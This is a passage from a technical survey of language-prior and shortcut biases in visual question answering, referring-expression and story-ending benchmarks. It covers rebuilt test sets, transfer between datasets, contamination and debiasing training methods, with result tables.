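The pairs also allow a better test of whether a network repeats its answer when the picture changes, because the correct answer nearly always differs between the two pictures. After training on VQA v1, the network with attention gave the same answer to both pictures in 59.9% of the pairs and got both right in 13.5%. After training on VQA v2, these figures were 49.4% and 17.7%.

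Training on all of VQA v2 brought the winner back to within about a point of its original score. The winner gained 4.9 points from the new training data, while the question-only network gained 1.6. Most of the winner's gain therefore seems to come from better use of the pictures, although more than half of it appeared only when the training data doubled.

### Reversed answer frequencies in VQA-CP

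VQA v2 weakens the language priors, but the ones that remain are the same in the training and test sets. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, made the two sets differ. Their VQA-CP, short for "VQA under changing priors", contains the same questions and pictures as the original datasets, sorted in a new way:

1. Merge the original training and validation sets, and group the questions that share both their opening words and their answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group if both answers are "white", but to different groups if one dog is black.
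2. Put one group into the test set.
3. List the words in the test groups that do not yet occur in the training groups, and put the group that covers most of them into the training set.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the test set holds about a third of the data, then put all remaining groups into the training set.

The third step ensures that models have seen nearly all the test vocabulary in training. The pictures in both sets are also of the same kind, and only the link between a question's opening words and its answer changes. In the version made from VQA v1, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

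Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested each model on the ordinary split of VQA v2, then did the same on VQA-CP v2.

| Model | All questions, ordinary split | All questions, VQA-CP | Yes/no questions, ordinary split | Yes/no questions, VQA-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the opening words | 32.06 | 8.76 | 64.42 | 19.36 |
| Question-only network | 43.01 | 15.95 | 67.95 | 35.09 |
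| Basic network with the picture | 51.61 | 19.73 | 73.06 | 34.25 |
| Network with attention | 52.02 | 24.96 | 68.89 | 38.35 |
| Network assembled from modules | 51.62 | 27.47 | 73.38 | 38.94 |
| Winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge | 59.71 | 36.33 | 77.91 | 41.01 |

The scores on yes/no questions are the strongest evidence here that the new test is not just harder. Random guessing would score about 50, and all the networks scored lower. Greater difficulty would push a model's score towards chance, but a model has to give the wrong answer systematically to score below it. In VQA-CP v1, for instance, the usual answer to questions beginning "Is there a" is "no" in training and "yes" in the test, and every model's accuracy on these questions fell by about 70%.

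But the new split also changes what the models learn. Each group goes entirely into either the training set or the test set, so a yes/no opening that occurs in both sets has only one of the two answers in training. If that answer is "no", a model can get all such training questions right by always answering "no", without using the picture. On the ordinary split, the same rule would sometimes fail. VQA-CP therefore shows how models behave when a prior has never failed in training, and probably overstates how much they rely on priors after ordinary training.

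The ranking of the models also changed. The attention network did slightly better than the modular network on the ordinary split, but worse on VQA-CP. Agrawal and colleagues found a larger reversal when they adapted the attention network to resist priors. The adapted network removes the opening words of the question before it selects the relevant parts of the picture. For a yes/no question such as "Is the cone green?", it extracts the word "green" and checks whether the picture shows that colour. It scored 31.30 on VQA-CP v2, 6.3 points more than the original attention network, but 48.24 on the ordinary split, 3.8 points less. The two splits evidently measure different abilities. Most of the advantage on VQA-CP v2 came from yes/no questions, on which the adapted network scored 57.99. On questions whose answer was neither yes/no nor a number, it scored 22.14 and the original scored 21.74.

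### Counterexamples to rules about words and objects

VQA v2 and VQA-CP both target the link between question and answer, so they may leave regularities that also involve the picture. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched for these in the VQA v2 training set. They turned each example into a list of the words in the question, the objects a detection network found in the picture, and the answer. An algorithm then found combinations that occurred in roughly eight or more examples. Each combination that included an answer became a rule, such as "if the question contains *what* and *sport* and the picture contains a racket, answer *tennis*". The researchers discarded rules that were right less than 30% of the time, and rules that added a condition to a simpler rule without becoming more accurate.

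This left about 1.12 million rules, of which roughly 90% combined words with objects. The tennis rule was right for 98% of the 667 training examples it applied to and 99% of the 291 validation examples. People would often reason the same way. The rule fails when, for example, someone in the picture has a racket but the question is about a soccer field in the background.

Dancette and colleagues used the rules to identify two groups in the VQA v2 validation set: 147,681 "easy" examples, where at least one applicable rule gives the right answer, and 63,298 counterexamples, where every applicable rule is wrong. The resulting test set, VQA-CE, can evaluate any model trained on VQA v2 without retraining, and it gives rough estimates of the two accuracies $a_1$ and $a_0$ in the formula above.

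| Model | All examples | Easy examples | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mined rules, combined by a weighted vote | 42.26 | 61.13 | 0.00 |
| Question-only network | 44.12 | 58.61 | 11.59 |
| UpDown, a network with attention to detected objects | 63.52 | 76.69 | 33.91 |
| BLOCK, which combines question and objects in a more complex way | 63.89 | 77.65 | 32.91 |
| ViLBERT, a network pretrained on pictures with captions | 67.77 | 80.50 | 39.24 |

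UpDown scored 43 points lower on the counterexamples than on the easy examples, and ViLBERT 41 points lower. Dancette and colleagues take such losses as a sign that the models use shortcuts. However, part of the gap must come from how they chose the examples. When all the applicable rules fail, the right answer is more likely to be unusual, or the annotators may have disagreed. Even a model without shortcuts would probably do worse on such examples. There is no human score for comparison.

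Comparing two models on the same examples gives better evidence. BLOCK scored 0.37 points higher than UpDown overall and 0.96 higher on the easy examples, but 1.00 lower on the counterexamples. So its small lead on the ordinary test seems to come from following the regularities more closely. ViLBERT did better than UpDown on both kinds of example.

Dancette and colleagues also looked for rules whose answer a model gave every time the rule applied. Under one rule, the answer is "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the picture contains a skateboard. UpDown and ViLBERT both gave this answer to all 31 validation questions to which the rule applied, including the four for which it was wrong. Models that follow the rule would be expected to do this, but some of the agreement between models and rules may be coincidence, because the researchers selected the rules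 with the highest agreement from a very large number, and most of their examples apply to ten validation questions or fewer.

A single model combining the mined rules scored more than 22 on the VQA-CP v2 test set, against 15.95 for the question-only network, so VQA-CP does not remove all shortcuts of this kind. Training methods tuned to VQA-CP changed UpDown's score on the counterexamples by less than two points.

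### Rewritten phrases in Ref-Adv (2020)

For referring expressions, Akula and colleagues first split the RefCOCOg test set using the results of their shuffled-word experiment. Ref-Easy contains the 8,034 phrases for which most people found the target even with the words shuffled, and Ref-Hard contains the other 1,568.

The researchers then used Ref-Hard to build Ref-Adv (2020). In each picture, they chose the object that people had most often confused with the target when the words were shuffled. Workers described this object using most of the original words. For example, "The blue bike behind the red car" became "The red car behind the blue bike". The researchers kept a phrase only if at least two of three other people found the right object from it, which left 3,704 phrases.

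| | Ref-Easy | Ref-Hard | Ref-Adv (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroundNet, which follows the output of a grammatical parser | 67.11% | 54.47% | 42.90% |
| Subject-relation network | 69.55% | 68.63% | 49.50% |
| MattNet, a more flexible modular network | 80.96% | 65.94% | 54.64% |
| ViLBERT | 85.93% | 72.00% | 70.90% |
| People | 98% | 95% | 96% |

People did almost equally well on all three sets, so the models' results can't be due to some sets being harder for people. The human scores come from 100 phrases per set and a majority vote among three workers, so they could be off by a few points, but not by enough to hide a loss like MattNet's 26 points.

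The models had their largest drops on different test sets. ViLBERT lost 14 points between Ref-Easy and Ref-Hard but only one more on the rewritten phrases in Ref-Adv. The subject-relation network, which has the same design as the one in the earlier shuffling tests, lost one point on Ref-Hard and then 19 on Ref-Adv. ViLBERT therefore struggles with some of the original RefCOCOg phrases, and rewriting them makes the task almost no harder for it. Ref-Hard phrases average 10.2 words, compared with 8.0 in Ref-Easy, and their pictures probably contain more easily confused objects.

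Akula and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that picks the same pastry whatever the order of the words. Their scores show that ViLBERT can't usually work this way. A model that ignored word order would choose the same object for a phrase and its rewritten version, so it would be right on at most one of them. If it scored 72% on Ref-Hard, it could score at most about 28% on Ref-Adv, far below ViLBERT's 70.90%. The corresponding limit for MattNet is about 34%, and it scored 54.64%. These limits are rough, because one phrase can have several rewritten versions and some versions add a word such as "not", which a model could use even if it ignored word order. Still, both models must have responded to the changes in many of the phrases.

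### Look-alike objects in Ref-Adv (2026)

Dong and colleagues produced most of the phrases in their Ref-Adv in four stages:

1. The researchers select photographs with at least three objects of the same category and put a number on each object.
2. GPT-4o picks out the two objects that are most alike. It lists what distinguishes this pair from the others, and what distinguishes the two from each other.
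3. GPT-4o combines just enough of these attributes into a phrase for one of the two objects. It can also describe the target by what it is not, by negating an attribute of its look-alike.
4. Three people check that the phrase fits only the target and that the picture contains another object that fits part of the phrase.

Separating the second and third stages was important because GPT-4o tended to add unnecessary details when it wrote the whole phrase at once. The researchers kept a phrase only if all three people approved it, and only 18.7% of GPT-4o's phrases met that standard. Annotators wrote other phrases themselves, and the finished set has 5,000 targets.

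Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 58.3% on this set when it reasoned step by step before answering, and 54.1% when it didn't. It scored about 90% on the older sets. Dong and colleagues see the drop as evidence that models rely on shortcuts and have gaps in their visual reasoning. But besides having longer phrases and smaller targets than the older sets, the new set takes some of its photographs from another collection and uses explicit negation in 21% of its phrases, compared with 1.4% in RefCOCOg.

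There is also no human score like the one for Ref-Adv (2020). The checkers first looked for the target themselves, but they then saw the correct box and could reconsider before giving their verdict. Their agreement shows that the phrases are acceptable once one knows the answer, but not how often people would find the target without help.

*RefBench-PRO* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses large, crowded photographs in which the target covers about 8% of the picture on average. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 71.4% across the five tasks that ask for a box. It scored 76.6% even on the one that describes the target only by visible properties such as colour, so accuracy can fall well below 90% without intricate phrases. The benchmark changes the size of the targets, the clutter and the number of similar objects together, so it doesn't show which of them matters most.

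The required answer format can have a still larger effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.1% on Ref-Adv (2026) but only 9.6% on the five tasks of Gao and colleagues. Qwen3-VL-8B did well on those tasks, so a mismatch in how Gemini states box coordinates is a likelier cause of the gap than the tasks being much harder to understand. GPT-4o had the highest score in the main comparison on Ref-Adv (2026), 63.7%, but it chose among numbered regions instead of drawing a box. It may also have benefited from having written most of the phrases.

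Newer models do better, though not as well as on the older sets. On a public subset of 1,142 cases, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 54.0% and Qwen3.5-397B, released in 2026, scored 68.0%. Sato, Sanda and colleagues (2026), in *FORUM*, report 65.1% for Qwen3.6-35B and 64.7% for Gemma 4 31B. Choosing the box on which three different models best agreed raised accuracy to 69.8%. On the three parts of the older RefCOCO+, Qwen3.6-35B scored between 79% and 92%. Neither group tested the leading proprietary models of late 2026.

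Sato and colleagues also provide some evidence that negation is not what makes the cases hard. Averaged over three levels of required overlap, Qwen3.6-35B scored 57.5% on phrases with a negation and 48.7% on the others. In 72% of the cases that the combination of three models got wrong, none of the three had found the target. These cases may be difficult for any system, or the models may share a weakness. A human score on the same cases would help to show which.

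### New endings for the Story Cloze Test

To reduce the clues in the endings of the Story Cloze Test, Sharma and colleagues collected 5,000 new five-sentence stories and tried two ways of obtaining wrong endings. In the first, a worker read four sentences and wrote both the right and wrong endings, as in version 1.0, but had to keep them similar in length, subject and tone. In the second, a worker received the complete story and changed its last sentence so that the story no longer made sense. The new sentence had to make sense on its own and be within three words of the original length, and the worker could not simply insert "not".

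The researchers compared the two methods with a classifier that sees only the endings. It scored 70.9% on endings from the first method and 69.5% on those from the second, so they preferred the second. After people checked the stories, the remaining 1,571 for validation and 1,571 for testing became version 1.5. The counts of short word sequences in its right and wrong endings differ about half as much as in version 1.0, measured by standard deviation.

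| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Top system on version 1.0 | 77.6% | 60.8% |
| Endings-only classifier | 71.5% | 64.4% |
| Ending closest to the story in word meaning | 53.9% | 59.4% |
| Ending that matches the mood of the whole story | 49.2% | 49.6% |
| Ending that matches the mood of the last sentence | 52.2% | 52.5% |
| People | 100% | 100% |

The top system compares the events, mood and topic of each ending with those of the story. On version 1.5 it lost 16.8 points and did worse than the classifier that never sees the story. Sharma and colleagues conclude that it had learned the biases of version 1.0 instead of understanding the context. The result fits that explanation, since the system also receives the endings and could pick up clues from them.

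The human score of 100% is weak evidence about difficulty, since the designers again kept only stories on which their raters had agreed. The baseline that compares word meanings provides better evidence. Its accuracy rose by 5.5 points, so the new stories are not harder for every method. The two mood baselines also kept their accuracy, but they were already close to chance and could not have dropped much.

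The repair only partly worked, since a classifier that never sees the story still scored 64.4%. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to patterns they had not found. The new procedure may have added one. One person used to write both endings, but now the right ending comes from the story's author and the wrong one from an editor, and a classifier could learn to tell the two writers apart.

### Pictures that contradict both the text and common knowledge

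Building a test like VQA-CP for today's vision-language models would be difficult, because researchers would have to control the models' training data. Many newer tests instead use pictures that contradict common knowledge. For example, a picture might show a drone with eight propellers, although most drones have four. If a model answers "four", it seems to be relying on a language prior. But some of these tests also include misleading text, and the wrong answer might come from that text instead.

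*VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates the two causes by giving each its own wrong answer. For example, prior knowledge might suggest four propellers, while the text mentions six and the picture shows eight. The model must choose among the three numbers, and its choice indicates which source it followed. The benchmark has 300 samples, each with two such conflicts.

A sample counts only if the model answers correctly when an ordinary picture, the text and common knowledge all agree, and gives the common answer when it receives no picture. Between 94% and 98% of the samples met both conditions, depending on the model. The table shows how often seven of the eleven models followed each source.

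| Model | Picture | Text | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.7% | 2.1% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 69.9% | 1.8% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.9% | 6.5% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.7% | 10.5% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 37.6% | 14.7% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.2% | 13.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 17.9% | 39.6% | 42.5% |

Ten of the eleven models answered from prior knowledge more often than from the misleading text, by over 10 percentage points. Larger Qwen3-VL models followed the text much less often. They also relied less on prior knowledge overall, but this decline was less steep, and the 4B model relied on it more than the 2B model did. A test that counted all these errors together would not have shown the difference.

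The design may inflate the figures for prior knowledge because the common answer is always option A, both in the conflicts and in the two checks. A model that chose A every time would pass the checks and appear to rely entirely on prior knowledge. Lu and colleagues swap the positions of the picture's answer and the text's answer between the two conflicts, so a preference for B or C should largely cancel out. Shuffling all three options would have removed the problem with A.

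The first check also uses an ordinary picture, so it doesn't establish that a model can recognise the unusual feature. A model that can recognise a drone but can't count eight propellers may answer "four" because that is its best guess. To distinguish this from a failure to use visual information, a test would have to show the unusual picture without the misleading text and offer answers that common knowledge doesn't favour.

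## Moving models to other datasets

A purpose-built test set can only break regularities that its designers know about. Most of the regularities described so far come from decisions about data collection, so a dataset that other people collected for their own purposes, making different decisions, should contain different regularities. A model that relies on the old ones should then lose accuracy on the new dataset, even if nobody has identified them.

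The other dataset may also be harder, so the useful comparison is between two models on the same test. If $a_{A\to B}$ is the accuracy on dataset *B* of a model trained on dataset *A*, the transfer gap is

$$\text{gap} = a_{B\to B} - a_{A\to B}$$

Both models answer the same questions, so the gap doesn't simply reflect the difficulty of *B*. But the model trained on *B* has also learned *B*'s own regularities, such as its most common answers, so a model trained on *A* could have all the relevant skills and still score lower. A small gap does not prove that a model follows the intended rule either, because two datasets can share a regularity.

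### From one VQA dataset to another

Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues measured transfer between four datasets in *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022). They trained two pretrained networks, ViLBERT and the newer ALBEF, on one dataset and tested them on all four. The datasets were VQA v2, GQA, Visual Genome and VizWiz. GQA's questions come from templates. Visual Genome has questions about whole pictures or parts of them, but no yes/no questions. VizWiz has photographs taken by visually impaired people and the questions they asked aloud about them. About 28% of these questions are unanswerable, often because the picture is blurred or misses the object.

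The table shows the results for a version of ALBEF that writes its own answers.

| Trained on | Tested on VQA v2 | Tested on GQA | Tested on Visual Genome | Tested on VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 72.1 | 50.1 | 39.2 | 19.8 |
| GQA | 50.3 | 64.2 | 22.8 | 12.5 |
| Visual Genome | 33.4 | 23.6 | 44.6 | 12.3 |
| VizWiz | 34.4 | 22.8 | 9.1 | 47.1 |

On each test dataset, the model trained on that same dataset did best. The other models scored lower, by between about 5 points (trained on VQA v2, tested on Visual Genome) and 41 points (trained on VizWiz, tested on GQA). Training on VQA v2 transferred best, although Visual Genome has about twice as many training questions. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the models largely learn to solve a particular benchmark rather than to answer questions about images.

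Some of the gaps arise simply because Visual Genome gives a model no training on yes/no questions, which make up a large part of VQA v2. To control for this, the researchers repeated the comparison using only test questions whose answers were common in both training sets.

| Transfer | Gap on all questions | Gap on questions with shared answers |
|---|---|---|
| Visual Genome to VQA v2 | 38.7 | 9.6 |
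| GQA to VQA v2 | 21.8 | 15.1 |
| VizWiz to VQA v2 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| VQA v2 to VizWiz | 27.3 | 23.9 |
| VQA v2 to GQA | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Unfamiliar answers seem to account for most of the gap in the first row and none of it in the last.

To look for other causes, Agrawal and colleagues read samples of the wrong answers. Some fit the language priors described earlier. ViLBERT trained on VQA v2 often answered "2" to Visual Genome questions where the right answer was "1". After training on Visual Genome, it sometimes answered "helmet" when asked what a bareheaded skateboarder was wearing for protection.

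Other errors suggest that the networks depended on how questions are usually phrased. In GQA, questions about dogs and cats mostly contain the word "animal", while Visual Genome has questions like "Who is holding the Frisbee?" ViLBERT trained on GQA was 47 points less accurate on Visual Genome than on GQA when the answer was "dog", and 43 points less accurate when it was "cat". Unfamiliar pictures are an unlikely explanation, because GQA's pictures come from Visual Genome. None of the rebuilt VQA test sets was designed to detect this kind of shortcut. But the evidence comes from examining errors after the fact, and a controlled test would have to rephrase the same questions.

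Not every transfer error involves a shortcut. GQA has many questions like "Is the cheese to the right or to the left of the empty plate?", which require more steps than typical questions in VQA v2. A model trained on VQA v2 may fail on them because it never learned to answer multi-step questions.

The datasets are also not fully independent. ALBEF's pretraining data included captioned pictures from COCO and Visual Genome, and the pictures in VQA v2, GQA and Visual Genome come from the same two sources. Moving a model among these three datasets therefore tests it more on new questions than on new kinds of picture. VizWiz is the most distinct source, and no ALBEF model trained on another dataset scored above 20 on it.

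### Fixed answers and strict scoring

Many VQA networks choose from a fixed list of answers that were common in training, which limits their score on other datasets. With the list from VQA v2, a network can score at most 96.7 on GQA and 43.6 on VizWiz. With the list from Visual Genome, it can score at most 52.7 on VQA v2. In every combination, however, the networks scored at least 21.5 points below the maximum, so missing answers were not their only problem.

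A network that writes its answers has no such limit, and Agrawal and colleagues conclude that this approach usually transfers better. Their results for ALBEF support this even on questions whose answers are on both lists. The version that writes answers scored higher in 11 of the 12 transfers, for example 51.2 against 43.8 from GQA to Visual Genome, though its larger output stage may have helped. For ViLBERT, however, the version that chooses from a list scored higher in 11 of the 12.

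The scoring explains at least part of this reversal. Under exact matching, "table" is marked wrong if the reference answer is "on table". The researchers therefore asked five people to judge each of ViLBERT's answers and counted an answer as correct if at least four accepted it. Accuracy was up to 33.5 points higher under this scoring, and the version of ViLBERT that writes answers did better than the other version on all four test sets.

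Strict scoring also widens the transfer gaps, because a model trained on a dataset learns how that dataset's answers are worded. Human judgement narrowed the gaps but did not close them. The judgements are also uncertain, since the five people split three to two on 32% of the questions, and the four-vote rule counts all of these answers as wrong.

### Language models on story endings

For the Story Cloze Test, the nearest equivalent to transfer is to test a language model that has not been trained on the labelled validation endings. The endings-only classifiers exploited differences in style between right and wrong endings, and this model cannot have learned those differences from the validation endings.

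*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports such a test. The researchers took the average log-probability that GPT-3 gave to the words or word pieces of each ending *e* after the story *s*, and chose the ending with the higher score:

$$\text{score}(e \mid s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(e_t \mid s, e_1, \ldots, e_{t-1})$$

Here *T* is the number of words or pieces in the ending. GPT-3 chose the right ending 83.2% of the time with no examples in the prompt, 84.7% with one and 87.7% with 70. The examples came from the validation set but included only right endings, so GPT-3 could learn the style of right endings from them but not how wrong ones differed. In 2017, Schwartz and colleagues had scored 55% by choosing the ending that was more probable under their language model.

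GPT-3's scores lack the correction that raised the 2017 model to 67.7%, so they may partly reflect a preference for ordinary endings. The log-probability of a whole ending has two parts:

$$\log p(e \mid s) = \log p(e) + \log\frac{p(e \mid s)}{p(e)}$$

The first part measures how probable the ending is without the story, and the second measures how much the story raises or lowers that probability. Suppose two endings have the same length. The first has a log-probability of −18 alone and −17 after the story, while the second has −24 alone and −19 after the story. The model chooses the first ending, although the story raised the log-probability of the second by 5 and the first by only 1.

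This preference would inflate accuracy if right endings usually describe more ordinary events, and reduce it if wrong endings do. It evidently hurt the 2017 model. Scoring the endings without the stories would show how often the preference alone picks the right one. The GPT-3 researchers used a similar correction on three other benchmarks, where it improved results, but didn't use it on this one. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) still applies the uncorrected method to XStoryCloze, a translated version of the 2016 test.

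*Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) lists scores on the English part of XStoryCloze for several older models. XGLM scored 75.9%, BLOOMZ 95.7%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 96.8% and GPT-4 (released in 2023) 99.6%. GPT-4's score leaves almost no room for the test to distinguish newer models.

These scores do not show how well the models would do on version 1.5, which has fewer clues in the endings. In *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction*, Cui, Che and colleagues (2019) reported that the pretrained network BERT scored 88.7% on version 1.0 and 80.7% on version 1.5. With only the endings as input, an extended version of BERT still scored 80.6% and 69.1%. But they trained their models on the validation stories of each version, so these are in-distribution results. *EventGround* (2024) does the same with all but 100 of the validation stories.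 A better test would run a current language model on version 1.5 without any such training, first with the full stories and then with only the endings.

### Test stories in the training text

A language model's training text may contain the test data, a problem known as contamination. The GPT-3 researchers searched the training text for sequences of 13 words that also occurred in the test stories, and found matches for two of the 1,871 stories. GPT-3 got both right, and leaving them out lowered its accuracy from 87.7% to 87.6%.

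This makes it unlikely that GPT-3 had memorised many complete test stories. The search would miss a paraphrase. It could also miss an ending copied without its story, because endings average fewer than nine words. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the same method flagged 29% of examples. GPT-3 scored 89.9% on those and 79.3% on the rest, but the flagged examples may have been easier.

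The search gives no evidence about later models, which had different training text. GPT-4's results in other languages offer a little evidence. It scored 77.6% on the Burmese text of XStoryCloze and 93.2% when that text was first translated into English. Translation changes the wording, so the second score probably does not depend on word-for-word recall of the English test, though a model that had memorised what happens in each story could still benefit. Version 1.5 offers some protection because its designers kept the test answers private, and Cui and colleagues had to submit their predictions for scoring.

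### RefCOCO scores and training data

The same problem affects referring expressions. A score on RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ or RefCOCOg is evidence of transfer only if the developer has not trained the model on any of the three. Their training sets are public and well suited to teaching a model to draw bounding boxes, so the developer would have to document leaving them out.

Dong and colleagues tested released models without further training, but the models' developers could already have trained them on these datasets, so we can't tell from the scores of around 90% how well the models would do on phrases and targets that someone else had collected. Such training could also have helped the models succeed when "the one" replaced the phrase. The phrases in Ref-Adv (2026) are new, but some of its photographs also come from COCO and its designers deliberately chose difficult cases, so it is not an independent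 sample of ordinary referring expressions either.

### Equally accurate models that diverge

A transfer score is measured on one trained model, and repeating the training can produce a model that behaves differently on new data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models with about the same in-distribution accuracy (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020).

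They distinguish this from cases where a misleading feature improves in-distribution accuracy. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous. The marks may carry information that the image of the lesion lacks, so the most accurate model on such data has to use them. All well-trained models would then share this fault. With underspecification, however, some of the equally accurate models may work well on new data, but the in-distribution test cannot identify which ones.

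In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on the ImageNet photographs 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the network's starting weights. They then tested all 50 networks on ordinary ImageNet pictures and on heavily pixelated copies.

| Test pictures | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across networks |
|---|---|---|
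| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.11 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The networks' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on the pixelated pictures as on the ordinary ones. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two randomly chosen networks differ on average by about 0.1 points on the ordinary pictures and 2.7 points on the pixelated ones. A network's accuracy on the ordinary pictures did little to predict how it would rank on the pixelated ones. Still, pixelation lowered accuracy by about 56 points on average, so the seed explains the differences between networks but not most of the loss.

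In another experiment, which concerns a shortcut more directly, they trained 100 versions of BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. They then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", did the same for other occupations, and compared the results with the share of women in each occupation in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions, although they all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test. The versions differed only in their random seeds, so chance had a large effect on how closely they followed gender stereotypes.

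Repeated training runs are needed to tell whether a small difference in transfer scores comes from a model's design. For example, the two versions of ALBEF trained on VQA v2 scored 51.7 and 51.1 on GQA questions with shared answers, a difference that could easily come from the random seed.

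## Training methods meant to prevent the shortcut

If a model fails because it relies on a cue, making the cue less useful in training should raise the model's accuracy on examples where the cue misleads. VQA v2 changed the data by using paired pictures, while debiasing methods change how the model learns from data that still contain the cue. Better accuracy under a debiasing method supports the claim that the cue caused the failures only if the model improved because it stopped relying on the cue, and several of the studies below found other reasons for the improvement.

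### Training beside a question-only model

In the method of Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, the researcher first trains a small model to predict the answer from the cue alone. For VQA, this model sees only which of 65 standard openings the question has. The main model, which receives the whole question and the picture, then trains with the small model as a fixed partner. For each training example, the method combines their predictions:

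$$\hat p = \text{softmax}\big(\log p_{\text{main}} + \log p_{\text{question-only}}\big)$$

A product of experts multiplies the probabilities that the main model and a second model give each answer, then rescales the products to add up to one. The loss depends on this combined prediction, but training changes only the main model, which answers alone at test time.

Suppose a question about the colour of a banana has three possible answers, and the question-only model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.90, "green" 0.08 and "brown" 0.02. The main model has learned nothing yet and gives each answer one third, so the combined prediction $\hat p$ equals the question-only model's. With the usual loss, $-\log \hat p(\text{right answer})$, each training example raises the main model's score for the right answer in proportion to $1-\hat p(\text{right answer})$ and lowers its score for each wrong answer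 in proportion to that answer's $\hat p$.

| Example | Push on "yellow" | Push on "green" | Push on "brown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow banana, main model alone | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Yellow banana, with the partner | +0.10 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Green banana, main model alone | −0.33 | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| Green banana, with the partner | −0.90 | +0.92 | −0.02 |

The answer for the yellow banana is highly predictable from the question, so a main model trained with the partner learns little from that example and more than usual from the green banana. If 90% of the bananas in training are yellow, 8% green and 2% brown, the pushes with the partner average exactly zero for every answer. A main model that ignored the picture would therefore not be pushed towards "yellow" on average, whereas one trained alone would get an average push of +0.57 towards it.

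The product resembles the earlier Bayes' rule calculation for the banana in deep shadow, with the partner supplying the language prior and the main model supplying the evidence from the picture. This division is exact only if the cue and the rest of the input are independent once the answer is known, and if each answer is equally common overall. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the main model learns little from the many examples its partner already gets right, so it effectively has less training data.

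On VQA-CP v2, the plain product hardly helped. It raised the accuracy of UpDown, the network with attention to detected objects, from 39.18 to 39.93. Clark and colleagues suspected that the independence assumption was too strong, so they let the main model decide how far to trust its partner on each example *x*:

$$\hat p = \text{softmax}\big(\log p_{\text{main}} + g(x)\,\log p_{\text{question-only}}\big)$$

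They call this version learned-mixin. The network learns the weight *g*, which is never negative, along with its other parameters. In two examples, *g* was 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?", where the usual answer "no" was right, and 0 for "Is this a photo or painting?", where "no" makes no sense. The method fails if the main model learns the prior itself and sets *g* to zero everywhere. A variant called learned-mixin +H therefore adds a penalty that keeps the partner's contribution far from uniform.

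*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) trains the question-only part at the same time as the main model. That part produces a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each answer, and the method multiplies the main model's raw scores by it before computing the loss. In the paper's illustration, the mask raises the probability of "yellow" for a yellow banana from 0.80 to 0.94, which cuts the loss from 0.22 to 0.06. For a green banana, it raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.20. After training, the researchers discard the mask.

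The table compares these methods. The VQA v2 score for untreated UpDown comes from Dancette and colleagues, and the scores for learned-mixin come from *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020).

| Network and training | VQA-CP v2 | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|
| RUBi's base network, ordinary training | 38.46 | 63.10 |
| The same network with RUBi | 47.11 | 61.16 |
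| UpDown, ordinary training | 39.18 | 63.52 |
| UpDown with learned-mixin | 48.69 | 63.26 |
| UpDown with learned-mixin +H | 52.05 | 56.35 |

A model that stops using the prior should lose some accuracy on VQA v2, where the prior still helps, so a small loss there doesn't count against the method. The gains on VQA-CP look large but are uneven. RUBi raised accuracy from 42.85 to 68.65 on yes/no questions and from 12.81 to 20.28 on number questions, but accuracy on all other questions was 43.20 before and 43.18 after. If the network had learned to make better use of the image, accuracy on those questions should have improved somewhat too.

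### Gains from the reversed answers

Teney and colleagues offer an explanation for this pattern. Answer frequencies in the VQA-CP test set are roughly the inverse of those in training, so a method can score well by favouring answers that were rare in training. To show how well, they built a guesser that looks only at a question's opening words and picks each answer with probability inversely proportional to its training frequency. If "1", "2" and "3" made up 60%, 30% and 10% of the training answers for some opening, it would choose them 11%, 22% and 67% of the time.

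Teney and colleagues also tried two changes to UpDown. The first trains the network normally but excludes its top answer at test time. The second adds copies of the training questions with random pictures and penalises the network for giving the right answer a high probability when the picture provides no evidence for it, with a weight that sets the strength of the penalty. The last column of the table shows accuracy on 8,000 examples they held out from the VQA-CP training set, where the common answers are the same as in training.

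| Method | Yes/no, test | Number, test | Other, test | Yes/no, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 79.45 |
| Guessing by inverted frequency | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 55.36 |
| UpDown, top answer forbidden | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 44.12 |
| UpDown, random pictures, weight 5 | 75.06 | 24.30 | 45.99 | 70.66 |
| UpDown, random pictures, weight 12 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 64.22 |

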